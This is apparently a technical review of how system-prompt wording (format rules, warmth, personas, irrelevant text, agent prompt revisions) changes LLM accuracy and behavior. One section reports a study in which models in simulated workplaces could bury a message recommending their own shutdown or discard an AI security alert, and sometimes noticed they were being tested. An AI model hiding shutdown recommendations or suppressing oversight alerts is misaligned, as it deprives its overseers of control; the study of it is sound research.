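Enforcing a format can also lower accuracy, even in a model that handles the instruction well. When GPT-5.4 nano had to produce valid XML, its math accuracy fell by 59 points. It skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Enforcing JSON caused no comparable drop, probably because OpenAI had trained the model mainly on that format.

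Sources disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it with constrained decoding usually lowers accuracy more. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on open models, has a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Lee and colleagues concluded the opposite, but their own data show that the balance varies by model. SmolLM3 lost 12 points on math when asked for JSON and 23 when constrained decoding enforced it, while Nemotron did slightly better overall with enforcement than without. A team that uses both should measure their effects separately.

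Many answers also changed even though the average loss was small. Without enforcement, the open models got about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text wrong. That is roughly 15 of every 100 questions asked, yet the score fell by only about 4 points, so the models must also have correctly answered about 11 that they had missed in free text. Some of these changes are run-to-run variation, which Lee and colleagues did not measure.

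They did account for rigid scoring, which would have exaggerated the effect. The average loss on math was 10.1 points when a program extracted answers by fixed rules, and 6.6 points when a model judge compared each answer with the correct one.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Splitting the work into two requests usually removed the loss in accuracy. In the first request, the model answered the question without being given a format. In the second, it was given the question, its answer and the format instruction, and it put the answer in that format. Describing the format more fully or adding examples of it did not remove the loss.

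On math, the six open models lost 5 to 10 points when they reasoned and formatted in one step. When they used two steps, they scored between 1 point below and 3 points above their free-form answers. Across all three reasoning tasks, the two-step method was significantly better than the one-step method in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2.

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with formatting. On the science questions, five of the six models scored higher after two steps than when they answered freely, by as much as 8 points. Undoing the loss from formatting could only return scores to the free-answer level, so the second request probably also gave the models a chance to correct mistakes.

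Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering worked almost as well on math and science, even though the prompt contained the format instruction from the start. The scratchpad was less reliable on logic puzzles, where it made results significantly worse in 8 of 24 comparisons.

Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX and had a model judge rate the results. Qwen3 32B scored 56.7% in free text and 6.8 points less in LaTeX. To check whether the judge disliked the markup, they removed it and had the judge rate the plain prose. It scored about the same as the LaTeX version, so the writing itself had become worse. Drafting in free text and converting to LaTeX afterwards cut Qwen's loss to half a point, but with hidden reasoning the loss was still 8.4 points.

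### Long schemas and cut-off answers

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format harms accuracy only when the task already pushes a model close to its limits. The main test used 100 hard competition problems and three prompts. A brief prompt asked the model to think step by step. A much longer one asked for JSON with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The third asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the extra work from that of the format.

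| Model | Brief prompt | Long prose prompt | Long JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet was unaffected, while Haiku lost 36 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 28. On easy school math problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

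Most of Haiku's loss came from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Under the JSON prompt, Haiku hit that limit on 49% of the problems, usually before it had reached a correct answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its score with the brief prompt. Such limits can distort any test of accuracy. Verma gave Qwen3 8B the same school math problems with different limits, and its accuracy was 52% at 256 tokens and 92% at 512.

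GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's argument. The model never hit the limit, and four times as many tokens raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 and found no loss of accuracy. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and asked for only two fields, reasoning and answer. When Fan tried a similarly short schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for the brief prompt in the same batch. GPT-4o-mini also did about as well with the short schema as with the brief prompt, but it fell to 47% with a schema that required structured steps and to 36% with the full schema. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the number of things the model had to fill in, and the word "JSON" had little effect.

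Sonnet may be more sensitive to format than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its scores under the other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. If so, the changed model was sensitive to format, since its score fell only when the prompt required a long schema.

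Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 problems from the AIME, a high school math competition, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. Ten answers changed for the worse and 3 for the better, so chance could explain the difference. A 4-point loss on science questions was not significant either. Fan cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

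A format instruction can raise accuracy in one subject and lower it in another, which an overall average doesn't show. On 300 graduate-level questions, answering in JSON raised Haiku's overall score by 2.3 points, but its score rose 15 points in law and fell 13 in physics. The JSON fields may have helped in law by making Haiku consider each option in turn. Each subject had only 100 questions and Fan ran them once, so the subject-level changes are rough estimates.

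### Constraints that the model had already met

A long JSON schema makes a model do something it would not have done otherwise. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, asked only for things the model had already done. They gave 21 models math problems, questions that require combining several facts, and programming tasks, and kept the tasks that each model solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints:

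- a method, such as working out each person's amount and then adding them up
- a length, such as at least 18 sentences
- a style, such as structured and logical
- a keyword to include or avoid
- a structure, such as numbered steps

They then added all five constraints to the task and ran the same model again. Its first answer had already met every constraint, so the model could have passed by repeating that answer.

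The models now failed many tasks they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, still solving 91% of the tasks it had solved before, while Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest model, solved 64%. Results also varied by task. GPT-4.1 mini still solved 94% of the math problems it had solved before, but only 51% of the programming problems.

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs. It wrote a long explanation with headings, as the constraints required, but then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to use the word "close" in the name of a function or variable. It added the word to the function's name. The code was correct, but the test failed because it called the function by its original name.

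These percentages can't be compared directly with the losses that Lee and colleagues or Fan reported. Qi and colleagues retested only the tasks that a model had already solved, so they could count new failures but not tasks that the model solved only after the prompt changed. Almost any change to the prompt would have lowered a score measured this way.

As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the math problems to be as long as the constrained versions without adding any constraint, and tested six models on them. They call the resulting loss negligible, but it averaged 5.4%, compared with 10.6% for the constraints. About half of the measured interference on math therefore came from rewording the problems rather than from the constraints themselves.

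The other half does seem to come from the constraints. When Qi and colleagues added only one, the 15 smaller models kept between 77% (length) and 85% (structure) of their solutions, depending on the constraint. With all five, they kept an average of 73%, so the length constraint alone was almost as harmful as all five together.

### When the rule and the task each make the other worse

A demanding task can also make a model follow a format rule less reliably. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this to prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later, which gets worse when people are busy. Mittal gave three models prompts that combined a writing task with a rule, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added other tasks to the same prompt and used a program to check whether the model still followed the rule.

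The models followed the rules 86% to 89% of the time with no extra task, and 67% to 72% of the time with five math problems added. Compliance seemed to drop most for rules about the end of a response. When Mittal added one math problem, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 50 percentage points less likely to finish with a required phrase, although only six prompts tested this. Compliance dropped much less for rules that apply to every word, such as a ban on commas.

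Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt ended with a reminder, but those prompts also put the rule under a prominent heading and left out the original writing task. The models had less to do, so the reminder may account for only part of the increase.

Mittal also measured how the rules affected accuracy, which fell by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and by 3 to 11 points on single math problems, but barely changed on trivia questions. Grading may explain some of this. On the multiple-choice questions, the grading program looked for a set phrase and otherwise took the first capital letter from A to D, so it could easily misread an answer written all in capitals or all in lowercase. On the trivia questions, it ignored capitalization.

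In the paper's most striking result, o4-mini's math accuracy fell from 93% with one problem and no rule to 27% with three problems and a rule. With five problems and a rule, accuracy was higher, at 54%. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, so the drop to 27% doesn't show how much harm the rule did.

Mittal put the rules in the user's message, and Qi and colleagues attached theirs to the task. The same rules might have a different effect in a system prompt, because position alone affected how well some models followed Eliav's rules.

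### Less reasoning, divided attention or limited capacity

Researchers have proposed three explanations for these accuracy losses, and each suggests a different remedy. If the instruction makes models reason less, letting them reason before they answer would help. If constraints distract them, the prompt should contain fewer constraints. If weaker models can't reason and format at the same time, a stronger model or a simpler schema would help.

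The best-supported explanation for the lower accuracy is that format instructions cut out some of the model's reasoning. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens, and answers were most likely to become wrong where the length had changed most. This correlation doesn't prove that lost reasoning caused the errors, since hard questions may produce both unstable lengths and unstable answers. Fan's test of GPT-4o gives more direct evidence. When the JSON had a field only for the answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. Adding a field for reasoning raised it to 59%. Both formats were JSON, so the missing reasoning must have caused most of the drop.

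Length alone can't explain every loss, however, and the content of the output seems to matter more. GPT-4o-mini wrote 852 tokens under Fan's full schema and 752 under the brief prompt, yet got far fewer answers right with the schema. When it had to produce valid JSON but no particular fields, it wrote only 436 tokens and did much better, at 51%.

Qi and colleagues favor divided attention as the explanation for the lower accuracy. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. At each step, they took the smallest group of tokens that together held half of the weight and checked whether tokens from the constraints were overrepresented in it. In seven models solving math problems, constraint tokens were more overrepresented when the answer failed than when it succeeded, especially toward the end of the answer. But the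 extra attention could be a result of the failure, because a model that has already gone wrong may have little else useful to attend to. Nobody has yet reduced the attention to the constraints and checked whether the answers improve.

Lee and colleagues' results with a hidden scratchpad also count against a simple version of this idea. The models had the format instruction in their context while they reasoned, yet most of the loss on math and science disappeared. No more than 3% of the scratchpad sentences mentioned formatting, so the models could apparently set the instruction aside until they needed it. Telling a model to do this may not be enough. When Qi and colleagues instructed six models to think first and meet the constraints afterwards, none improved by more than 2 points and one lost 12.

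Fan attributes the losses to limited capacity. That fits the steady decline in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as the schema grew, which cut-off answers can't explain. But nobody can measure capacity separately from the losses it is supposed to explain. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate with the brief prompt, so their scores on it did not predict which would lose accuracy. Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens on problems where Haiku used 665, which Fan takes as a sign of spare capacity. It could equally mean that Haiku was more likely to run out of tokens, which is what happened. Model size did not predict the losses either. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a format instruction lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy more than SmolLM3's, though SmolLM3 has less than a tenth as many parameters.

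## Experiments with tone, persona and irrelevant text

Many lines in a system prompt set a friendly tone, give the assistant a character or supply the date, rather than specify the content or format of an answer. Researchers have tested whether such lines also change how accurate a model is, how readily it agrees with users and how it behaves as an agent. Instructions about tone and character often have side effects, which differ from model to model. Irrelevant text can also have large effects if someone searches for the wording that works best, but incidental details that researchers varied at random made little difference on average.

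### Warm and friendly prompts

Companies sometimes edit the tone of a live assistant, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok in 2025. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) mainly studied retrained models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but they also tested a warm system prompt on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The prompt told the model to talk to users "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend" and to change only its communication style.

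The models then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. In some versions the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm prompt's largest increases in error rate, 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came with these wrong suggestions. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of retraining, but they were non-local because the prompt targeted only style and still changed accuracy.

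In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tried nearly the same prompt on two other models, along with seven prompts of their own. They used 6,716 test items from 11 benchmarks. The table compares the warm prompt with a minimal one that asked for direct, concise answers and banned emotional language.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, minimal | GPT-4o mini, warm | Llama 3.1 8B, minimal | Llama 3.1 8B, warm |
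|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 83.9% | 43.1% | 56.1% |
| Trivia | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| Medical reasoning | 60.9% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
| Honesty under pressure | 12.0% | 44.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| Safe answers to risky requests | 77.1% | 84.6% | 80.6% | 81.7% |

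The same text lowered GPT-4o mini's math score by 7 points and raised Llama's by 26. The test had 1,319 problems, so chance can't explain either change. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed prompt happened to help the weaker model organize its reasoning. Testing this would require an equally long prompt without warmth, which they did not include.

GPT-4o mini's loss on trivia may be partly an artifact of rigid grading, since the program could reject a chatty answer that was right.

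The minimal prompt also isn't neutral, because it asks for short answers, and that alone can lower accuracy. A fairer comparison is between two other prompts that don't ask for brevity, one asking for a polite, friendly tone and the other making emotional connection the highest priority. With the emotional prompt, both models scored 1.6 to 6.7 points lower on math, logic, misconceptions and medical exam questions, but higher on programming, by 17 points for GPT-4o mini and 6.5 for Llama. The two models' results are more alike in this comparison than in the table. But the friendly prompt also asked for accurate answers and the emotional one didn't, so warmth may not fully explain the differences.

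Shi and colleagues also measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whatever they believe. In each of 900 questions about philosophy, politics and language research, a user described themselves and stated an opinion, and the model then chose an answer. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o mini chose the user's answer 93% of the time and Llama 96%. The warm prompt lowered both rates by about one percentage point. This doesn't contradict the finding of Ibrahim and colleagues, because rates that high could hardly rise, and the questions asked for opinions rather than facts.

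Three of the prompts tried to limit warmth to the situations that call for it, but they also had side effects. One told the model never to agree with false claims and to save sympathy for vulnerable users. It raised Llama's honesty score from 50% to 76% but lowered its math score from 39% to 33%. Another told the model to leave out "unnecessary warmth" on factual questions and to acknowledge feelings briefly on sensitive ones. A model judge then rated GPT-4o mini's replies to people seeking counseling at 3.35 out of 5 for empathy, lower than the 3.67 it gave under the prompt that banned emotional language. Shi and colleagues think the model applied the rule about factual questions too widely. The prompt also capped sympathy at two sentences, which could also have lowered the score.

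### Expert roles and incidental details about them

Many system prompts open by giving the model a role, such as an expert in mathematics. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that every version of an expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

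The effect also depended on the kind of task. On MT-Bench, where a model judge grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, long descriptions of an expert raised scores in five of eight categories. The score for extracting information rose by 0.65, while the score for coding fell by the same amount. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the smaller differences, such as a loss of 0.1 in math, may well be noise.

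A role can also change safety behavior. When the system prompt gave the model the role of "Safety Monitor", it refused more attacks on all the safety benchmarks, with a gain of 17.7% on one. This is a targeted effect, since the role is meant to make the model refuse attacks. A developer who adds the role to an ordinary assistant would want to know whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

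Both studies suggest keeping roles short. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, the shortest description did the least harm on MMLU. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues added irrelevant details to the role, performance dropped by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. A writer might add such details to make a character more vivid, without expecting them to affect performance.

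### Semantic leakage

An irrelevant detail can also turn up in the answer itself. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named this *semantic leakage* in their 2024 paper *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* In their best-known example, the prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, and the model has to complete a sentence about his job. It completes the sentence by making him a school bus driver. Liking yellow is no evidence of a person's occupation, but the word "yellow" is associated with school buses, and that association influences the answer.

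The 2024 experiments detected leakage by comparing a model's completion of a sentence that included a detail with its completion of the same sentence without it. The same comparison works for a system prompt. If the prompt has a line saying the assistant is a retired sailor, a tester can ask for business advice with and without that line and look for nautical metaphors or an unexpected interest in shipping companies. The experiments used short completions and older models, so they show that leakage happens but not how often in current products.

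### A search for unrelated prompts that raise accuracy

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, asked how far irrelevant text can change a model's performance. They used a program to search for system prompts that were unrelated to a task on the surface but raised the score on it. The search had five steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions told it to avoid the subject of the task and any advice about being correct or careful, and to rely on tone, ritual or character instead.
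2. A filter rejected candidates that contained forbidden words. For math, the list included "equation", "calculate" and "number".
3. The program tried each surviving prompt on a batch of training questions and kept the best five.
4. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 new variations on those five, and the program tested them on fresh questions plus some from earlier batches. It did this three times.
5. The program compared the best prompts on a separate validation set and kept the winner, which the researchers then scored on test questions that had played no part in the search.

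The winning prompts are strange. In the one for Qwen3.5-27B on school math, the model is an archivist who burns each inquiry in a brazier until only one symbol is left. Its instructions are to use few words and a low, gritty tone, and not to describe the heat or the smoke.

The next table compares the winning prompts for Qwen3.5-27B with a standard reasoning prompt, which asks the model to think step by step.

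| Benchmark | Reasoning prompt | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 73.5% | 88.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3% | 54.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 41.9% | 67.1% |
| Average | 59.8% | 73.2% |

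The unrelated prompts even beat PromptWizard, a program that writes prompts tailored to each task, which averaged 68.0%. Two of the other three models gained less. OLMo 3 7B improved from 49.4% to 57.8%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 35.9% to 37.7%. The third and smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did slightly worse than with the reasoning prompt.

A search selected these prompts after testing up to 96 candidates for each task and rewriting the best ones three times. They show what irrelevant text can do when it is chosen for its effect. An ordinary edit isn't chosen this way, so the 13-point gain is not an estimate of its effect. That estimate would require the average effect of all the candidates, including those the search discarded.

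The prompts are also more relevant to the tasks than their subjects suggest. Because the filter worked on words, it could not remove analogies. In the prompt for graduate-level science, four tiles fall into a tray and only one fits the empty slot, which describes a multiple-choice question with four options. Batorski and colleagues acknowledge this kind of reframing when they analyze a similar prompt about catalog cards. They also found that the prompts were about as distant from descriptions of the tasks as random text was, but their measure mostly compares subject matter, so it would probably miss a shared structure.

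The same applies to a second set of experiments, in which the search rewarded some other behavior, such as always choosing option A. On elementary science questions, the best prompt made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a direct order to pick the first answer. The instructions for writing candidate prompts had called for text that would lead a model to the first option. One winning prompt describes a cave where only the first breath is visible and tells the model to ignore the rest, which is a disguised order to pick the first option. The method did much worse when the goal was harder to hint at. A direct order made Qwen3.5-27B give a prime number as its answer 66% of the time, while the best disguised prompt did so 15% of the time.

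### Whether an output limit explains the gain

Batorski and colleagues limited every response to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A model that reasons step by step can use that up before it reaches an answer. In Verma's tests, a related model scored 40 points lower on school math with the same limit than with one twice as high. The reasoning prompt encourages long responses, while most of the winning prompts forbid explanation, so the limit could have lowered scores only for the reasoning prompt.

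Several results fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-27B gained most on the academic and graduate-level questions, which usually take long reasoning, and nothing on elementary science, which takes little. Its scores with the reasoning prompt are also suspiciously low. It got 33% on GPQA, where guessing gives about 25%, and it barely beat OLMo 3 7B, which is a quarter of its size.

The best evidence comes from a single prompt that the search chose for all seven benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-27B, this prompt describes an "output filter" that removes context, justification and explanation. It is an ordinary instruction to give only the answer, and it averaged 73.3%, the same as the exotic prompts written for each benchmark.

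A test with gibberish supports the same reading. Batorski and colleagues had the generator write prompts made mostly of meaningless strings such as "b9#yk-w3". On GPQA, the best of these scored 55.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, about as well as the readable prompts. They conclude that readable content isn't necessary for raising accuracy. But the example they print also contains plain English commands, including "No extra text" and "Do not write more", and those may have raised the accuracy.

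Batorski and colleagues do not report how many responses the limit cut off, so we don't know how much it contributed to the difference in scores. Repeating the comparison with a limit of several thousand tokens would settle this. Until then, the results are weak evidence that burning-scroll imagery in a prompt improves reasoning, and fairly good evidence that a prompt can raise a score by changing how much the model writes.

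### Twelve details varied at random

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured the average effect of each of 12 scenario features. They chose the features in advance and set each one at random, instead of searching for the text with the largest effect. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 11 simulated workplaces.

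In each workplace, the model could do something its users would not want. In one, it sorted messages for a chief executive and could bury a message that recommended shutting the model down. In another, it ran a spam filter and could discard a security alert about an AI system. Järviniemi and colleagues call such acts *unsanctioned behavior* and used a model judge to detect them.

Some of the 12 features were instructions in the system prompt. One gave the model a goal, for example by telling it that "practical outcomes take priority over abstract principles". Another set how independently it should act, with wordings from "You Can Just Do Things" to an instruction to defer to humans. A third discouraged actions that people would disapprove of. Other features looked incidental. The scenario could be set on any of eight dates between July 2024 and April 2026, and the model could be told to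 put its reasoning inside tags with any of eight names, such as "thinking", "planning" or "cot".

The researchers drew each feature independently, so the effect of a date, for example, is an average over many combinations of goals, tags and other features. That average is closer to what a product team needs to know about an ordinary edit than its effect in one carefully chosen combination.

### Odds ratios

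Järviniemi and colleagues report the effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 means that a change doubles the odds. In this example, they would rise to 2 to 9, which is a probability of about 18%.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Probability after |
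|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

This scale makes changes to rare and common behavior easier to compare. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first makes the behavior five times as common. The odds ratio is about 5.2 for the first change and about 1.2 for the second.

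To separate the 12 effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of the features on a logarithmic scale:

log(odds of unsanctioned behavior) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b is the starting level for a particular model and workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature's current setting. If switching from one setting to another raises c by 0.69, the odds double, because e^0.69 is about 2.

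### Instructions mattered more than dates and tags

The largest effects came from four features: giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with those of the people around it, discouraging disapproved actions, and telling it how independently to act. In 92% of the cases where goals and conflicts had a clear effect in a particular model and workplace, they increased unsanctioned behavior.

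Tag names had very small effects, and only a couple of these were clearly different from zero. One was the effect of "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" in the most capable group of models. That name appears often in published tests of AI safety, so models may have learned to behave differently when they see it. The date did not have a large effect either, and it did not shift behavior in a consistent direction. Rephrasing the user's instructions had almost no effect, but changing their substance, such as the threshold for reporting a problem, had a large one.

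Irrelevant text had opposite effects on different companies' models, which an overall average would hide. The researchers varied how much unrelated material a scenario contained, for example by doubling the number of emails to sort from 8 to 16. Anthropic's models behaved worse with more unrelated material and Meta's behaved better, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results.

The results about goals also need some caution because the right action was debatable in four of the workplaces. In one, a user told the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the judge counted any failure to send it as unsanctioned. The newest Claude models often asked the user to clarify first, which may be reasonable. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out these four workplaces, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.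 The effects of most other features stayed about the same.

The workplace scenarios were not typical of everyday use. Models rarely misbehaved in the first versions, so the researchers revised the scenarios until models misbehaved more often. They tested the revisions on random combinations of features, which reduces the risk of favoring one feature over another but doesn't make the scenarios less artificial. Some models noticed that they were being tested, and Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion of this in 30% of the runs that the researchers checked.

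### Why irrelevant text mattered in one study and hardly in the other

Selection accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. If irrelevant prompts had no effect on accuracy on average, but their individual effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 96 prompts would typically raise accuracy by 7 or 8 points, even without any rewriting. A study that reports the best prompt and a study that reports the average could therefore both be right about the same model.

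The studies also measured different things. Accuracy on a hard question depends on how much the model works out before it answers, and a prompt on any subject can reduce that by telling the model to be brief or silent. Whether an agent hides a message depends more on what it is told and allowed to do, which a date or a tag name doesn't change. Järviniemi and colleagues found that incidental details of a scenario had small effects, but they didn't measure accuracy, so their results don't guarantee that effects on accuracy would also be small.

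The experiments also differed in how much of the text they changed. Batorski and colleagues replaced the whole system prompt with irrelevant text of up to about 180 words, while Järviniemi and colleagues changed only a date or a tag within a scenario full of emails, documents and instructions. Editing a deployed prompt of several thousand words is more like changing the date or tag.

Adding up the separate effects of the settings still misses much of the behavior. For a few pairs of models and workplaces, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same configurations 30 times to estimate how much of the behavior anyone could predict from the settings. Their formula captured about half of that predictable part on average, and only after they added features specific to each workplace. Some of the rest may come from interactions, in which one line changes the effect of another. The researchers looked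 for a few interactions and found none, but they did not search widely.

Some product teams use programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep whichever version scores best. Like the search in *Spurious Prompts*, this can produce a prompt that works only on the task used to select it. In that search, the prompt selected for OLMo 3 7B on medical exams scored 49% on those exams but only 14% on school math, where the prompt selected for math scored 90%. Part of the gap in math scores probably comes from the answer format, since a prompt tuned on multiple-choice questions may ask for a letter when the answer is a number. A team that tested only medical questions would see an improvement without noticing that the prompt had made math performance worse.

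## Before-and-after tests of real prompt revisions

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the edits to study their effects. Developers edit prompts to make a product work better, and they often change several things at once. A few studies have taken revisions made for that purpose, run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and compared the results item by item. Even when a revision raises the overall score, the model usually fails some items it passed before. Most of these studies ran each version only once, so some of the new failures are due to chance.

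### Two revisions of a coding agent

Mini-swe-agent is an open-source program that lets a language model repair software by typing commands. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) ran the agent before and after each of two changes that its developers had made to its prompt. The agent used Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent resolves an issue if its repair passes all the tests for that issue.

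The first revision mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work. The old prompt told the agent to submit when it had completed its code changes. The new one told it to submit when it had completed all its work, including reading, editing and testing, and said that the agent could do none of these after submitting. The developers also renamed the submission command from MINI_SWE_AGENT_FINAL_OUTPUT to COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT. The share of issues resolved fell from 56.4% (282 issues) to 50.6% (253 issues).

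This looks like a non-local effect, because the revision was about submitting repairs and the agent got worse at producing correct ones. But the targeted behavior may have failed instead, since an agent that submits too early or never submits also fails the tests. Muse and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities or test the three changes one at a time.

The second revision changed how the agent issues commands. The old prompt required exactly one specially labeled code block per response and included a warning that the software would reject anything else. The new prompt let the model call a command tool directly, any number of times per response. The number of issues resolved rose from 189 (37.8%) to 312 (62.4%).

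That rise overstates what better wording can do, because the developers also changed the format in which the agent saw the results of its commands. The starting score was also unusually low. The same model had resolved 56.4% of the same issues with the earlier version of the agent, so the old format in the second comparison probably suited the model badly.

### Slices that got worse

An overall score can rise while performance on some kinds of task falls. Muse and colleagues, who were developing a method for ranking tests, checked for this by dividing the 500 issues into *slices*, which are groups of similar test items scored together. Their program put issues in the same slice if the agent had worked on them in a similar way and had mostly succeeded, or mostly failed, under the old prompt. Each slice held 5 to 19 issues, and half held only five or six.

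| Revision | Resolved before | Resolved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Way of issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The first revision made more than half of the slices worse. The second made a fifth of them worse, even though the agent resolved 123 more issues overall. For comparison, Muse and colleagues kept the old prompt and replaced Devstral with Kimi K2 Thinking, another company's model. That change made 13 of the same 52 slices worse.

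They also measured each change's effect on how the agent worked, using ten features of its logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing. By this measure, rewording the submission instructions had a larger effect than changing the command format or replacing the model. Part of that effect may be a measurement artifact, because the program that read the logs identified a submission by the new command name and so may have misread the last step of every run under the old prompt.

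### How many slices would get worse by chance

Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all. A slice where the agent had resolved every issue with the old prompt couldn't improve, and one failure was enough to count it as worse. Random variation in such slices could therefore only count against the new prompt.

The researchers report no second run of either unchanged prompt. They repeated part of their analysis 30 times, but those repetitions drew different samples of slices from the same results. To limit randomness, they set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step.

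Agents' scores can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes this variation across ten runs of several agents on the same 500 issues. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), scores from single runs on this benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The 5.8-point drop after the first revision is near the top of that range, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The 24.6-point rise after the second revision is far above that range.

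Results on individual tasks vary more than the total. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two sets of first attempts by the same coding model at temperature 0, under identical conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other.

This rate gives a rough idea of how many slices would have gotten worse without any edit. If 11.5% of the 500 issues flipped, half of them in each direction, about one in ten of the 282 resolved issues would fail on a rerun. A slice of six resolved issues would then have a 47% chance of at least one new failure:

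1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

For a slice of ten, the chance would be 65%. If successful and unsuccessful slices were about the same size, roughly 29 of the 52 slices in the first comparison were successful. With a 47% to 65% chance for each slice, about 14 to 19 of them would get worse by chance, but 28 did. In the second comparison, about 23 of the 60 slices were successful. About 11 to 15 of them would get worse by chance, and 12 did.

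These estimates use a flip rate from another model and other tasks, so they could be well off. Still, they suggest that the first revision harmed many kinds of task, while the 12 slices that got worse after the second could all have done so by chance. Running each old prompt a second time would have measured the flip rate directly and taken 500 more attempts.

### Rewrites by a prompt optimizer

Mitra and Mahmud studied prompt revisions written by GPT-5. In each of up to three rounds, GPT-5 read the questions a smaller model had gotten wrong and rewrote that model's prompt. Mitra and Mahmud then ran the first and final prompts on test questions GPT-5 had never seen.

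| Test | Model | Items | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
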